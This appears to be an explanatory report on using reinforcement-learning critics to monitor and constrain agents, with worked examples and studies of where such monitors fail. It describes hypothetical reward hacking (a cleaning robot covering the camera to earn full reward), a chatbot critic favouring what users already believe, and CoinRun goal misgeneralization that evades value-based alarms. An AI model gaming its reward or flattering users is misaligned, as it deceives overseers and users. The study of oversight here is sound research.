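# Learned value functions as a point for monitoring and constraining reinforcement-learning agents

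## Value functions, critics and what an overseer can do with them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. Engineers use it to train game-playing programs, robots and language models. Many of its algorithms train a critic alongside the part of the agent that chooses actions. The critic, usually a neural network, estimates how much reward the agent will collect from its present situation onward. Engineers use critics because they make training more efficient. The estimates also interest overseers, the people or programs that have to keep an agent within bounds, because they indicate in advance how much reward the agent's behaviour is likely to bring.

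### States, returns and values

An agent acts in steps. At step t it is in a state sₜ, a description of its situation that contains everything relevant to what can happen next. It takes an action aₜ, and the environment responds with a reward rₜ, which is a number, and a new state. The agent's policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability that it takes action a in state s. One run from start to finish, such as a single game or a single delivery, is an episode. The return at step t is the sum of the rewards from that step to the end of the episode, usually with less weight on later ones:

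Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), a book-length survey of the field, gives the example of a task with a reward of 1 on completion. With γ = 0.99, finishing in 15 steps is worth 0.99¹⁵ = 0.86 and finishing in 17 steps is worth 0.84, so the agent has a reason to finish sooner. The discount also sets how far ahead the sum of rewards effectively reaches. A γ of 0.95 corresponds to about 20 steps, which is two seconds for a robot that acts ten times a second, so harm a minute later hardly affects the sum. With γ = 1, every reward counts equally, which works when episodes have a definite end.

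Nobody knows the return until the episode is over, and two episodes that start in the same state can have different returns, because chance enters both the policy and the environment. A value function averages over that chance. The state-value function

V(s) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s]

is the expected return from state s if the agent follows its policy from there on. The action-value function, or Q-function,

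Q(s, a) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s, aₜ = a]

is the expected return if the agent first takes action a, however unlikely the policy was to pick it, and follows the policy afterwards. The difference between the two is the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The advantage is positive when an action is better than the policy's average choice in a given state and negative when it is worse. Its average over the policy's choices in that state is zero.

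A value function is defined for a particular policy, so changing the policy changes the values even if the environment and rewards stay the same. The policy and environment determine the function exactly, whether or not anyone has computed it. A critic is a learned estimate of a value function and can be wrong, and most of the difficulties for oversight come from its errors.

### A delivery robot with two routes

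In a simple hypothetical example, a robot has to carry a parcel across a building. The short route gives a reward of 10 but passes a staircase, which the robot has a 0.10 chance of falling down. The long route gives a reward of 7, with a 0.01 chance of a fall. A fall adds 1 to a separate harm total, and the robot receives the reward whether or not it falls. The choice of route is the only decision, and there is no discounting.

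The reward values are Q(start, short) = 10 and Q(start, long) = 7, with no averaging needed. For harm, we define the expected cost Qᶜ in the same way, with costs in place of rewards. This gives Qᶜ(start, short) = 0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 0 = 0.10 and Qᶜ(start, long) = 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.01.

| Route | Expected reward, Q | Expected cost, Qᶜ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short | 10 | 0.10 |
| Long | 7 | 0.01 |

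A policy that always takes the short route has V(start) = 10 and an expected cost of 0.10, or about ten falls in a hundred deliveries. A policy that chooses the route by tossing a fair coin has V(start) = 8.5 and an expected cost of 0.055. Under the coin-tossing policy, the short route has an advantage of +1.5 and the long route has an advantage of −1.5, so training that favours actions with a positive advantage will move the robot towards the stairs.

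The reward value of 10 is accurate, but the stairs don't affect it. An overseer who cares about falls needs the second column of numbers, and so needs a cost critic, which is a network that learns to estimate expected cost instead of expected reward.

### How a critic learns

The most direct method lets the episode finish, adds up the rewards and moves the estimate part of the way towards the total:

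V(sₜ) ← V(sₜ) + η[Gₜ − V(sₜ)]

Here η is the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of each update. This method is called Monte Carlo estimation. Its targets are observed outcomes, but they are noisy, especially when events are rare. A robot that takes the long route a hundred times has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of never falling. If it never falls, its average recorded cost will be 0, although the true value is 0.01.

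Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) used this method in *π\*0.6*, at the robotics company Physical Intelligence. Their system is a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Alongside it they trained a value function on full observed returns, without a discount. The value function in effect forecasts how many steps remain until the task succeeds, rescaled to run from −1 up to 0 at completion. It outputs a probability distribution over 201 possible values, and the mean of that distribution serves as V. They chose this estimator because it was simple and reliable, though they accept that others could in principle do better with data from mixed sources.

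Bootstrapping avoids the wait. After a single step the agent has one real reward and the critic's own estimate for the next state, and together these make a target. The gap between that target and the old estimate is the temporal-difference error:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

The update is then V(sₜ) ← V(sₜ) + ηδₜ. The error δₜ measures how much the expected return changed over one step, after counting the reward received. Suppose the delivery robot's cost critic correctly outputs 0.10 for the short route. A fall produces an error of 1 − 0.10 = +0.90, and a safe trip produces 0 − 0.10 = −0.10. Weighted by their probabilities, the two errors cancel. So even a correct critic has an error on every trip, and an overseer cannot tell from one large error whether the critic was wrong or the robot was unlucky.

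Murphy gives an example in which bootstrapping spreads the value of a reward back one square per episode. Three squares stand in a column with a goal below the last. Entering the goal gives a reward of 1, γ is 0.9, and all estimates start at 0. The agent learns by Q-learning, which trains each estimate towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. After the first episode, only the move from the third square into the goal has a nonzero estimate, which is 1. After the second episode, the downward move from the second square has an estimate of 0.9, and after the third, the downward move from the first square has an estimate of 0.81.

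Bootstrapping can also spread errors. A learner can become unstable when it combines bootstrapping with a neural network (or any other approximate representation) and with data from a policy other than the one it is evaluating. In a standard counterexample that Murphy reproduces, every reward is 0, so every true value is 0, and the critic's parameters grow without limit even though some settings would represent these values exactly. Practitioners can reduce the problem by, for example, computing the targets from a frozen older copy of the network. Many critics also blend Monte Carlo estimation with bootstrapping by counting several real rewards before using an estimate for the rest. The method behind a number still matters to an overseer, because a bootstrapped estimate rests partly on other estimates, while a Monte Carlo estimate rests on observed outcomes.

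### What the critic does for the policy

In an actor-critic method the policy is the actor, and the two components learn together. The actor takes an action, the environment supplies a reward and a new state, and the algorithm computes δₜ. The critic's weights then shift so as to shrink that error. The actor's weights θ shift as well:

θ ← θ + ηγᵗδₜ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ)

The last factor is the direction of weight change that makes the chosen action more probable. The update makes the action more likely when δₜ is positive, meaning the action turned out better than the critic estimated, and less likely when δₜ is negative. Because δₜ is a one-sample estimate of the advantage, this basic version is called advantage actor-critic.

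The algorithm could use the raw return in place of δₜ, and the policy would still improve on average, but more erratically. In the delivery example both routes earn a positive reward, so without a critic every trip makes the route it took more likely, in proportion to the reward of 10 or 7. Only the difference between the two rewards shows which route is better. Subtracting the value of 8.5 turns the rewards into +1.5 and −1.5, which reduces the noise in learning without changing its average direction.

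The critic therefore does its work during training. The trained actor can choose actions without it, and whoever deploys the agent may simply leave it out, so an overseer who wants its estimates in deployment has to keep it running. (Q-learning is different: the agent takes whichever action has the highest Q, and the value estimates are all the policy there is.)

Amin and colleagues' method, RECAP, uses the value function to label each recorded action as better or worse than expected, then trains the policy on all of the data with that label as an extra input. At run time the policy receives the "better" label. They report that this more than doubled the rate of completed work on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved the failure rate. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) adapts RECAP to humanoid robots in shops. Its value function receives only the camera view and the instruction,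 not the state of the robot's body, so that it does not depend on the design of one policy model. The value function's estimates still reflect the performance of the policies that generated its training data.

### Reading an estimate, and letting it limit behaviour

An overseer can use value estimates to monitor an agent without affecting its behavior, or to constrain the agent by changing what it does.

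*Progress Probes P²* (2026) defines a runtime monitor for robots as a function that takes everything observed so far in a run and returns a single number, which is higher the less the run resembles a successful one. A good monitor separates failures from successes early. A critic fits this definition once its sign is reversed. Amin and colleagues plot their value function over a successful folding task and a failed manipulation task, and the estimate drops where the robot makes a mistake and climbs as it makes progress. These two episodes show that a value function can track mistakes and progress, but they don't show how often a drop means a real mistake.

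An overseer can constrain an agent during training, by setting a limit on expected cost (a cost budget) that rules out some policies, or at run time, by having a separate component compare the critic's estimate for a proposed action with a threshold. A rule that forbids the delivery robot any route with an expected cost above 0.05 leaves only the long route. Each delivery then earns 3 less, and falls drop from about ten in a hundred to one in a hundred. But if the cost critic wrongly estimates 0.04 for the short route, the rule allows that route without checking the estimate. An overseer who was only monitoring the estimate might compare it with the record of falls.

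Accurate predictions of failure do not guarantee helpful interventions. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, which they call a critic, to predict partway through a task whether another language model would fail. The critic resembles a value function for a task with a reward of 1 for success, but it isn't used to train the agents it monitors. Given a failing run and a successful one, it rated the failing run as more likely to fail about 94% of the time. When it predicted failure with enough confidence, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning to the agent's input. On a set of question-answering tasks, one agent's success rate fell from 64% to 38.5% under the least harmful version of the intervention. Another agent's success rate did not fall under its best version.

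Their explanation is a piece of accounting. Let p be the share of tasks the agent fails when left alone, r the share of those failures that intervention rescues, and d the share of successes that it ruins. Then

change in success rate = p·r − (1 − p)·d

In a pilot on simulated household tasks, one agent failed about 89% of the time, with r around 12% and d around 56%. The formula gives 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56, a gain of about 4.5 percentage points. An agent with the same r and d that failed only half of its tasks would lose 22 points. On the full set of household tasks, the pilot agent's best gain was 2.8 points.

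These figures come from language-model agents interrupted mid-task, and they may not apply to a robot that has a safe alternative. Sending the delivery robot the long way round, for example, doesn't ruin any deliveries. The accounting still applies because it makes no assumption about the kind of agent. *RESCUE* (2026) similarly argues for testing monitors on vision-language-action robots together with the interventions they trigger. A critic's predictive accuracy and the benefit of acting on its predictions need to be measured separately.

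Both uses assume that someone has trained a critic. *ExToken* (2026) describes two ways of improving a vision-language-action model by reinforcement learning. One is RECAP, which begins by training a value function. The other, group relative policy optimization, uses no value function and instead compares sampled attempts with each other. Many language models are now trained without a critic too. A delivery robot trained this way could settle on the short route just as firmly, and fall just as often, but its training would never produce an estimate of 10 or of 0.10. For oversight, it therefore matters how useful those estimates are, given the ways they go wrong, and what changes if they are never learned.

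## What a value estimate says about an agent and what it leaves out

The delivery robot's estimate of 10 for the short route is a forecast of how much reward will follow. It doesn't support the conclusion that the robot wants to go past the stairs, or that it has worked out how to get past them.

### One number, and what it is relative to

The value estimate is already 10 before the robot sets off, when it has received no reward. Two Q-values for the same state rank the routes by expected return, as a preference would, but a single V does not, because it estimates the return from the state without comparing routes. Even when the Q-values rank one route higher, the actor in an actor-critic agent may take the other. The critic can also output 10 without representing any of the steps that would make up a plan.

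An agent's intentions are even harder to infer from its value estimates. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024) uses an established definition of an intention's content as a state of affairs that the agent aims at and commits to. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) gives a test for separating intended outcomes from foreseen side effects. An agent intended an outcome of its action if guaranteeing the same outcome under a different action would make that other action just as good for the agent. Suppose the delivery robot takes the short route and falls. If the long route were certain to cause a fall too, it would still earn only 7, so the robot did not intend the fall, however high the fall's expected cost. Applying the test requires knowing how the value would change if the outcomes changed, which the estimates of 10 and 7 don't show.

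A value estimate also depends on the reward function and the policy, as the delivery example showed, and on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by 100 would turn the two routes' values into 1,000 and 700 without changing which route is better. An overseer therefore can't compare raw estimates between agents with different rewards, or apply one alarm threshold to all of them.

### Five premises

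The argument for overseeing an agent through its critic has five premises:

1. The agent's expectations sit in a separate component.
2. The component's output is accurate.
3. The agent's behaviour follows that output.
4. The overseer can tell which outcomes make up the number.
5. All this survives further training.

If they all hold, an overseer can read the critic to find out what the agent is heading for, and change the critic to redirect the agent. An alarm can work even if the critic has no influence on behaviour, as long as the critic's output predicts what will happen.

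A critic with its own output may still share part of its network with the actor, in which case it is not a fully separate component. In the essay *Human preferences as RL critic values*, Seth Herd points out that the game-playing systems AlphaZero and OpenAI Five have a critic "head", a set of output layers on top of a network body that the actor also uses. An overseer can easily read the head's value estimate, but much of the computation behind it happens in the shared body, and altering the body also alters the actor.

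A value estimate has to be accurate in the situations where the overseer relies on it, which are often unusual. Low average error on the training data is weak evidence of this accuracy, especially because a policy optimized for high estimates tends to lead to situations where the estimates are too high.

Whether the critic directly determines behaviour depends on the type of agent. It does in Q-learning, where the agent chooses actions by their estimated values, and in agents that predict the outcomes of several plans and pick the plan whose outcome the critic scores highest. A trained actor runs without its critic, so editing the critic of an actor-critic delivery robot would not change its deliveries until training resumed.

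A value estimate combines outcomes of every kind into a single expected return. The overseer can't tell from that number alone which outcomes contributed to it, and has to get this information from somewhere else.

An overseer who edits the critic will find the last premise hard to satisfy, because training moves the critic's output towards the rewards the agent receives. Suppose the delivery robot uses Q-learning with a learning rate of 0.1, and an engineer sets its estimate for the short route to 0 to keep it off the stairs. The robot then prefers the long route, which has an estimate of 7. But most Q-learning agents occasionally try other actions, and every trial of the short route still earns 10. After n trials, the short route's estimate is 10(1 − 0.9ⁿ), which passes 7 at the twelfth trial, and the robot goes back to the stairs. The edit lasts only if the engineer also changes the reward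 or stops the learning.

### Herd's proposal and the heroin objection

Herd, who has modeled the brain's dopamine system computationally, suggests that human preferences may largely be the output of something like a critic. On this hypothesis, when a person values freedom, their concept of freedom triggers a dopamine response, much as a hungry mouse has a dopamine response to a light that reliably comes before food. Most of the good evidence comes from animals making short, easy predictions, and Herd accepts that nobody has direct data on abstract ideas. He adds that the scheme might work for AI even if the human brain works differently.

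The scheme assumes a capable system that is still under human control and whose critic governs what it pursues. Engineers would prompt the system to think about a concept such as human flourishing, which would activate its internal representation of that concept. They would then strengthen the connections from that representation to the critic, so that the concept received a high value. The critic's output would also show how strongly the system would pursue whatever it was currently representing. Herd thinks this would be a great improvement on rewarding good behaviour and guessing what internal structure produced it. He notes that engineers would still have to decode or evoke the right representations and decide what they really want the system to value, and that the values might shift once the system was out of their control.

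A commenter on the essay objected that heroin would strongly excite most people's reward systems, but it would be wrong to say that they prefer heroin. The critic governs how the actor learns, but a person's values depend on the history of that learning, and the actor stores the result. Someone who removed the reward circuitry from a person's brain and studied it alone would conclude that the person valued heroin. The commenter also argued that some of the critic's signals reward early behaviour only because it leads to something useful, so a high value for something doesn't show that the agent cares about it for its own sake.

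Herd replied that the critic is directly involved when people think about consequences before acting. Someone who considers taking heroin and foresees withdrawal and degradation refuses because the critic gives that part of the outcome a very negative value. If the consequences never came to mind, the decision would rest on the critic's estimate that the drug will feel wonderful. Herd agreed that habits bypass the critic, at least until the action is over, and that the result can be a complicated interaction between the critic, the actor and a model of the world.

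Part of the disagreement comes from treating reward circuitry and a learned critic as the same thing. Reward circuitry responds to the drug itself, while a critic estimates what will follow and can learn that addiction does. Herd's reply still weakens the case for using the critic as a readout. The same critic rates heroin high and heroin followed by withdrawal low, so an overseer also has to know which predictions the rest of the system supplies to it. The reply makes a reasonable case that behaviour follows the critic in agents that choose by comparing predicted outcomes, but that case doesn't extend to an actor that runs on trained habits.

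Towards Keeperhood (2026), in *[Advanced Intro to AI Alignment] 2. What Values May an AI Learn?*, an introduction on the forum LessWrong, shares some of Herd's optimism. It argues that an AI with a clear critic that determines its goals is better for alignment than one whose goals have no definite location. But it doubts that anyone can yet tell what a critic network values by inspecting it, or that interpretability research will make this possible in time.

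Its main illustration is a hypothetical chatbot with a separate critic that learns to predict the approval of human raters. According to the paper, current language models don't have such a component. The designers hope the critic will learn to score honest answers highly by comparing each answer with what the system itself represents as true. The critic could instead compare the answer with what the user believes. Both comparisons are about equally complicated, but the second predicts approval better, because raters penalise what they think is false. The two give similar scores in most conversations. They differ when the user is mistaken, and in those cases the critic that predicts reward more accurately favours telling users what they already believe. The author says to take this thought experiment with a grain of salt, but it shows how a critic can predict reward accurately while its designers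 seriously misread what its estimates stand for.

### A cleaning robot with a value of 9

An overseer cannot always identify the outcomes behind a value estimate, even when the critic is perfect. Suppose a cleaning robot works in a room with a ceiling camera. At the end of the episode, it earns 10 if the camera's picture shows no dirt, and it loses 1 for the effort of a full work session. If the robot cleans the whole room, its undiscounted return is 10 − 1 = 9. If it spends the session fetching a cloth and hanging it over the camera, the picture still shows no dirt, and the return is again 9.

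An accurate critic therefore outputs the same value, 9, for a robot that is about to clean and one that is about to cover the camera. More training data would not help, because both estimates are correct. If covering the camera took less effort, its estimate would be higher, and an overseer who treated high values as a sign of good work would trust the robot that covers the camera more than the one that cleans.

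A robot with a 90% chance of earning 10 and a 10% chance of earning nothing also has a value of 9. A critic that outputs a probability distribution over returns, like the one in Amin and colleagues' robots, would distinguish this gamble from a certain 9, but not cleaning from covering, since both earn 9 every time.

The overseer needs estimates of something other than total reward:

| Expected by the end of the episode | Clean the room | Cover the camera |
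| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward for a dirt-free picture | 10 | 10 |
| Reward for effort | −1 | −1 |
| **Total value** | **9** | **9** |
| Camera covered (1 = yes) | 0 | 1 |
| Dirty patches left on the floor | 0 | 5 |

### Splitting the number by type of reward

The mildest change keeps the reward function and splits it into parts. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, give the example of an agent that swerves in a racing game. Its Q-values show that it preferred to swerve, but not whether it did so to get closer to the goal or to avoid an obstacle. If the reward is a sum of meaningful types, R = ΣR_c, then the value is a sum too:

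Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

The agent learns a separate value function, Q_c, for each reward type c. To explain why the agent prefers one action to another, the overseer subtracts the two actions' values type by type. Suppose, with invented numbers, that swerving scores +8 on avoiding obstacles, +3 on progress, −4 on tyre wear and −2 on fuel, compared with driving straight on. Juozapaitis and colleagues define a minimal sufficient explanation, whose positive part is the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. Here the disadvantages total 6, and the 8 for avoiding obstacles outweighs them by itself, so the overseer can report avoiding obstacles as the main reason for the swerve.

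The parts must describe the policy the agent actually follows. An earlier method, HRA, trains each Q_c as if the agent would pursue only reward type c, then adds them up to choose an action. Juozapaitis and colleagues tested it in a small grid containing cliffs, a monster, gold and treasure. From the square directly below the best treasure, the right move was up. The HRA agent moved right instead, hit the wall and stayed there until the episode ended. Its gold estimate was based on a policy that would go on to collect gold, and its treasure estimate on one that would go on to collect treasure, but the agent acted on their sum and collected neither.

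Their own version first finds the action with the highest total, then updates every part as if the agent will take that action. They prove that, under standard conditions, this converges to the correct parts when the agent stores its estimates in a table. With simple networks in the grid, the learned parts came very close to the exact ones, while HRA's stayed far off. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) reports that, in a simulated highway, HRA learned about as well as training on an undivided reward. But good driving scores don't establish that the separate estimates, which an overseer reads, are accurate.

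Reward decomposition also works with a separate actor. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* builds it into a broad class of actor-critic algorithms to help engineers find out why learning fails. Decomposition can also distinguish the value of intermediate steps from the value of the final goal. In a moon-landing game, Juozapaitis and colleagues separated the reward for a safe landing from the extra rewards that guide the craft towards the pad, so a high value for being near the pad can be told apart from a high value for landing. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) says such explanations may help laypeople but need further steps before anyone can act on them.

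Decomposing the reward can't distinguish the cleaning robot's two behaviours, because both get the same score on each part, 10 for the picture and −1 for effort.

### Forecasting things other than reward

A general value function replaces the reward in the sum with any signal that someone can measure. For a signal z,

Q^z(s, a) = E[zₜ + γzₜ₊₁ + γ²zₜ₊₂ + … | sₜ = s, aₜ = a]

and a critic can learn it by the same methods as before. The cost critic from the delivery example is a general value function whose signal is harm. For the cleaning robot, the signal could be 1 if the camera ends the episode covered and 0 otherwise. An accurate forecast would then be 0 for cleaning and 1 for covering, and the overseer could step in before the cloth went up. Someone has to think of the signal in advance, though, and measure it during training with a sensor that the robot can't also cover.

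Successor features forecast many signals at once. The designer describes each step by a list of features φ, such as whether the final picture is dirt-free, how much effort the robot spent and whether the camera ends up covered. The agent learns the expected discounted total of each feature, written ψ(s, a). If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, with weights w, the value is the same weighted sum of the totals:

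Q(s, a) = w · ψ(s, a)

In the example, the weights are w = (10, −1, 0). Cleaning has ψ = (1, 1, 0) and covering has ψ = (1, 1, 1), so both have a value of 9. They differ only in the third feature, which has a weight of zero and so doesn't affect the value estimate. An overseer who changes that weight to −20 can recalculate the values immediately, and cleaning stays at 9 while covering drops to −11. The new values are still calculated for a robot that follows its old policy after the first action, so they don't show what it would do after retraining on the new reward.

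All these forecasts add up events over time, so they don't show when the events happen. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and Inam, 2025) trains a separate forecast for each future time step. An overseer could use these forecasts to see whether a robot will cover the camera in the next minute or at the end of its shift, and so how long there is to intervene.

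### Recording the expected outcomes

An overseer might prefer to see the expected situations themselves. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning: Targets, Methods and Needs* (2025) counts 16 works that explain an action by presenting expected future states and 10 that do so by presenting expected rewards.

Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, argue that these states have to be recorded during training. They claim to have proved that no method can recover an agent's intended outcomes from its Q-values afterwards, but their theorem covers only decision problems with more than one optimal policy, and the proof is a single small example. In the example, one action from the start state leads to an upper state and the other to a lower state. In each of these, the better final move earns 2 and the worse one earns 1. The start state therefore has a value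 of 2, and nobody can tell from this value which branch the agent will take.

This is right about a single value, but an overseer may have more information. Someone with the full table of Q-values and a model of the environment could start with the upper action, follow the highest-valued action from there, and see the agent collect its 2 in the upper branch. The only remaining uncertainty would be the tie at the start, which an arbitrary rule breaks. In the cleaning case, a simulator that included the camera would show the cloth covering it. The theorem also understates the ambiguity, which can arise without ties. A robot that has learned only to clean and another that has learned only to cover the camera both have a value of 9.

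The remedy that Yau and colleagues propose is a "belief map", H(s, a), which holds the expected discounted number of future visits to every combination of state and action. It closely resembles the successor representation, an older idea that amounts to successor features with one feature per state. During Q-learning the map changes alongside the Q-values:

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + η[1(s, a) + γH(s′, a′) − H(s, a)]

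Here 1(s, a) adds one visit to the current state-action pair, s′ is the next state and a′ is the highest-valued action there. Multiplying each expected count by its reward and adding the results gives Q(s, a). Yau and colleagues prove that this equality holds throughout training if both tables start at zero and the reward depends only on the state and action.

The map records what the agent learned in training, so it can differ from what the agent does in simulation. In blackjack, Yau and colleagues compared a well-trained agent with one that had learned from a small, fixed set of games. The second agent's map gave too much weight to going bust after taking another card, which explained why it stopped drawing early. In a taxi game, the maps for the best and second-best actions showed two equally good routes, an example of the ambiguity in their theorem.

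The proof doesn't extend to neural networks, which start from random weights. Yau and colleagues warn that a faulty map could lead people to attribute the wrong intention to an agent. Checking that the map reproduces the Q-value isn't enough to rule this out, because different maps can give the same value. For the cleaning robot, a map that ends with a clean floor and one that ends with a covered camera both give a Q-value of 9.

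Full maps also grow quickly. The taxi game has 500 states and 6 actions, which make 3,000 state-action pairs. Each pair needs a map with 3,000 entries, so the complete table has 9 million. Yau and colleagues suggest recording a small set of human concepts instead of every state. That would make the maps practical for larger problems, but the cleaning robot's map would then reveal a covered camera only if the concepts included the camera.

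## Whether a critic's readings reveal that an agent will fail

For a critic to serve as an alarm, its estimate only has to fall before the agent fails, and not fall otherwise.

### What a useful reading must do

A useful reading separates runs that will fail from runs that will succeed, early enough for someone to act and with few false alarms. Researchers usually measure the separation by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen failing run gets a more alarming score than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

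*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) reports all of these for a real robot working at a stove. Its monitor reads the internal features of the robot's policy and is not a critic. It caught 8 of 11 failures and raised one false alarm in 8 successes. Its warnings came a median of two seconds before the human operator stopped the attempt, which is ample time for a program to halt the arm but very little for a person who has to look up first. The AUROC was 0.84, but with only 19 attempts the uncertainty interval runs from 0.64 to 1.00.

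Catching more failures usually means accepting more false alarms. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) combines two signals, unfamiliar observations and erratic actions. An alarm that requires both signals still predicts 91% of failures and raises far fewer false alarms than one that either signal can trigger. The paper recommends the more sensitive either-signal alarm for settings where a failure could endanger people.

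In theory, an exact value function is the best available forecaster of success. In *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026) consider a task whose only reward is 1 for success at the end, so the undiscounted value is the probability of success. They grade forecasts made during a run by the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome. They prove that the policy's value function has the lowest expected score, essentially because an average minimises squared error and a value is an average. The score penalises forecasts that don't match the real frequencies or don't tell runs apart. If a robot succeeds 60% of the time, a constant forecast of 0.6 matches the frequencies perfectly, but it scores 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24 and can't warn of failure because it is the same for every run.

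The proof is about the exact value function. A learned critic can rely on any feature that happened to predict reward during training.

### The coin and the wall

In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, which gives a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common actor-critic method, to train an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

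They also examined the critic by comparing its average output on 950 images from different stages of the levels, some with a coin in view and some without. The estimate was much higher at the end of the level than anywhere else, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. When they traced which parts of the image most affected the estimate, the end wall stood out at least as much as the coin.

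The critic had learned to use nearness to the end wall as a proxy for reward. This worked well on the training levels, where an agent near the wall was always about to collect 10. On the test levels, an agent that had run past the coin and would earn nothing got about the same high estimate as one that was about to succeed. An alarm triggered by a drop in the estimate would not go off when the agent passed the coin.

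Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate was highest just to the left of the wall, so an agent following the critic's values would have stopped there or come back after passing through. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it passed through and kept moving right. They describe the actor as having learned a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy".

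In the training levels, nothing lay beyond the wall, so "move right" and "move to the wall" called for the same actions and earned the same reward. The actor could therefore learn one goal while the critic learned the other, without training correcting the mismatch. This undermines the premise that behaviour follows the critic's output, at least for an actor that doesn't use the critic when it runs. An overseer who took the critic's highest value as the agent's destination would have been wrong all 114 times. The critic was still of some use as an alarm, but only after the agent had gone through the wall, when the critic's estimate was lower.

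This evidence comes from one game and one training method, and the training levels made the mistake easy to make. When 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agent ran past the coin much less often.

### Asking for help in the same game

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tried to use a CoinRun agent's own uncertainty to detect when it needed help. They trained the agent with PPO on levels with the coin at the end, then ran it on 1,000 levels with the coin in random places. Whenever the agent seemed uncertain, a second agent, trained on levels with randomly placed coins, chose the action.

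Five signals measured uncertainty from the probabilities the actor gave to its possible actions. One triggered a request for help when the probability of the most likely action fell below a threshold. All five did better than never asking for help, but clearly worse than asking the same number of times at random moments.

The problem was that the agent mostly asked for help at the right-hand wall, after it had missed the coin, and rarely when it met the coin in the middle of the level. Random requests came throughout the level, so the helper often took over while the coin was still ahead. An anomaly detector that examined the agent's observations, or the actor's internal representation of them, did only about as well as random requests.

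Trinh and colleagues did not test the critic, so their study doesn't show that a value-based alarm would have done as badly, but their results are a reason for pessimism. To find out what was achievable, they trained two more help-seeking policies directly on the test levels. The policy that received the raw image asked for help 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The policy that received the agent's internal features asked 6.1% of the time when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent, mostly near ledges. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal features don't capture the coin at all. A critic that shares those features with the actor would also lack information about the coin, which fits what Langosco and colleagues found.

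Action signals can do better with a detector trained on them. *ActProbe* (2026) learns to turn the action outputs of robot policies into failure probabilities and raises alarms before the failures become visible.

### A relay race between walking robots

A critic did give some warning in a different test. Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023), in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers*, used four simulated walking robots: Humanoid, the two-legged Walker2d, the one-legged Hopper and the four-legged Ant. For each robot, they trained ten agents with each of several algorithms. They stopped one agent partway through a successful run and had another take over the body from there. The second agent passed if it went another 500 steps without falling.

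The postures were recoverable, since the first agent had continued from them successfully, but they were often unfamiliar to the second. Soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that trains Q-functions alongside the actor and encourages varied behaviour, generally produced the lowest failure rates. Even so, SAC agents controlling the Humanoid failed on 38% of the states taken from other SAC agents, compared with 0.92% for the agents that had produced those states.

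Lan and colleagues then read each SAC agent's Q-value for the action it would take at the moment of the handover. These are the averages, with their spreads, for states that came from other SAC agents:

| Robot | States it then failed from | States it passed | States from its own runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humanoid | 103 ± 136 | 305 ± 182 | 590 ± 21 |
| Walker2d | 298 ± 135 | 394 ± 112 | 522 ± 73 |
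| Hopper | 337 ± 47 | 355 ± 29 | 363 ± 20 |

The Q-values were lower on average before a failure in all three robots. This was also true when the states came from agents trained by other algorithms. The comparison leaves out the Ant, which rarely fell.

An alarm based on the critic's values would be less reliable than the averages make it seem. If the spreads describe individual states and the values are roughly normally distributed, the AUROC is about 0.81 for the Humanoid, 0.71 for Walker2d and 0.63 for Hopper. Lan and colleagues give no alarm threshold or false-alarm rate, and a threshold based on the agent's own runs would work badly. For the Humanoid, a threshold of 500 would trigger alarms on most of the states the agent passed as well as on those it failed. The agents that passed later earned almost as much as the agents they took over from, so much of the drop from 590 to 305 reflects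 unfamiliarity rather than danger.

Their training method gives better evidence that the ranking is informative. It restarts the agent from states it visited earlier in training, each time choosing the state with the lowest Q-value from a handful of candidates. The Humanoid's failure rate on states from other SAC agents was 19.7% with random restarts and 5.8% with restarts from the lowest-valued of five candidates. Lan and colleagues found that the number of candidates had little effect for Hopper, where the Q-values barely differ.

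The results probably differ because the agents failed in different ways. A walking robot that loses its balance stops earning reward, and its critic learned from many such falls early in training. The CoinRun agent failed while running competently towards the wrong place, which had never reduced its reward in any training level. A critic's readings therefore seem more likely to reveal incompetence than the skilful pursuit of a wrong goal, although two studies with different games and algorithms aren't enough to establish this.

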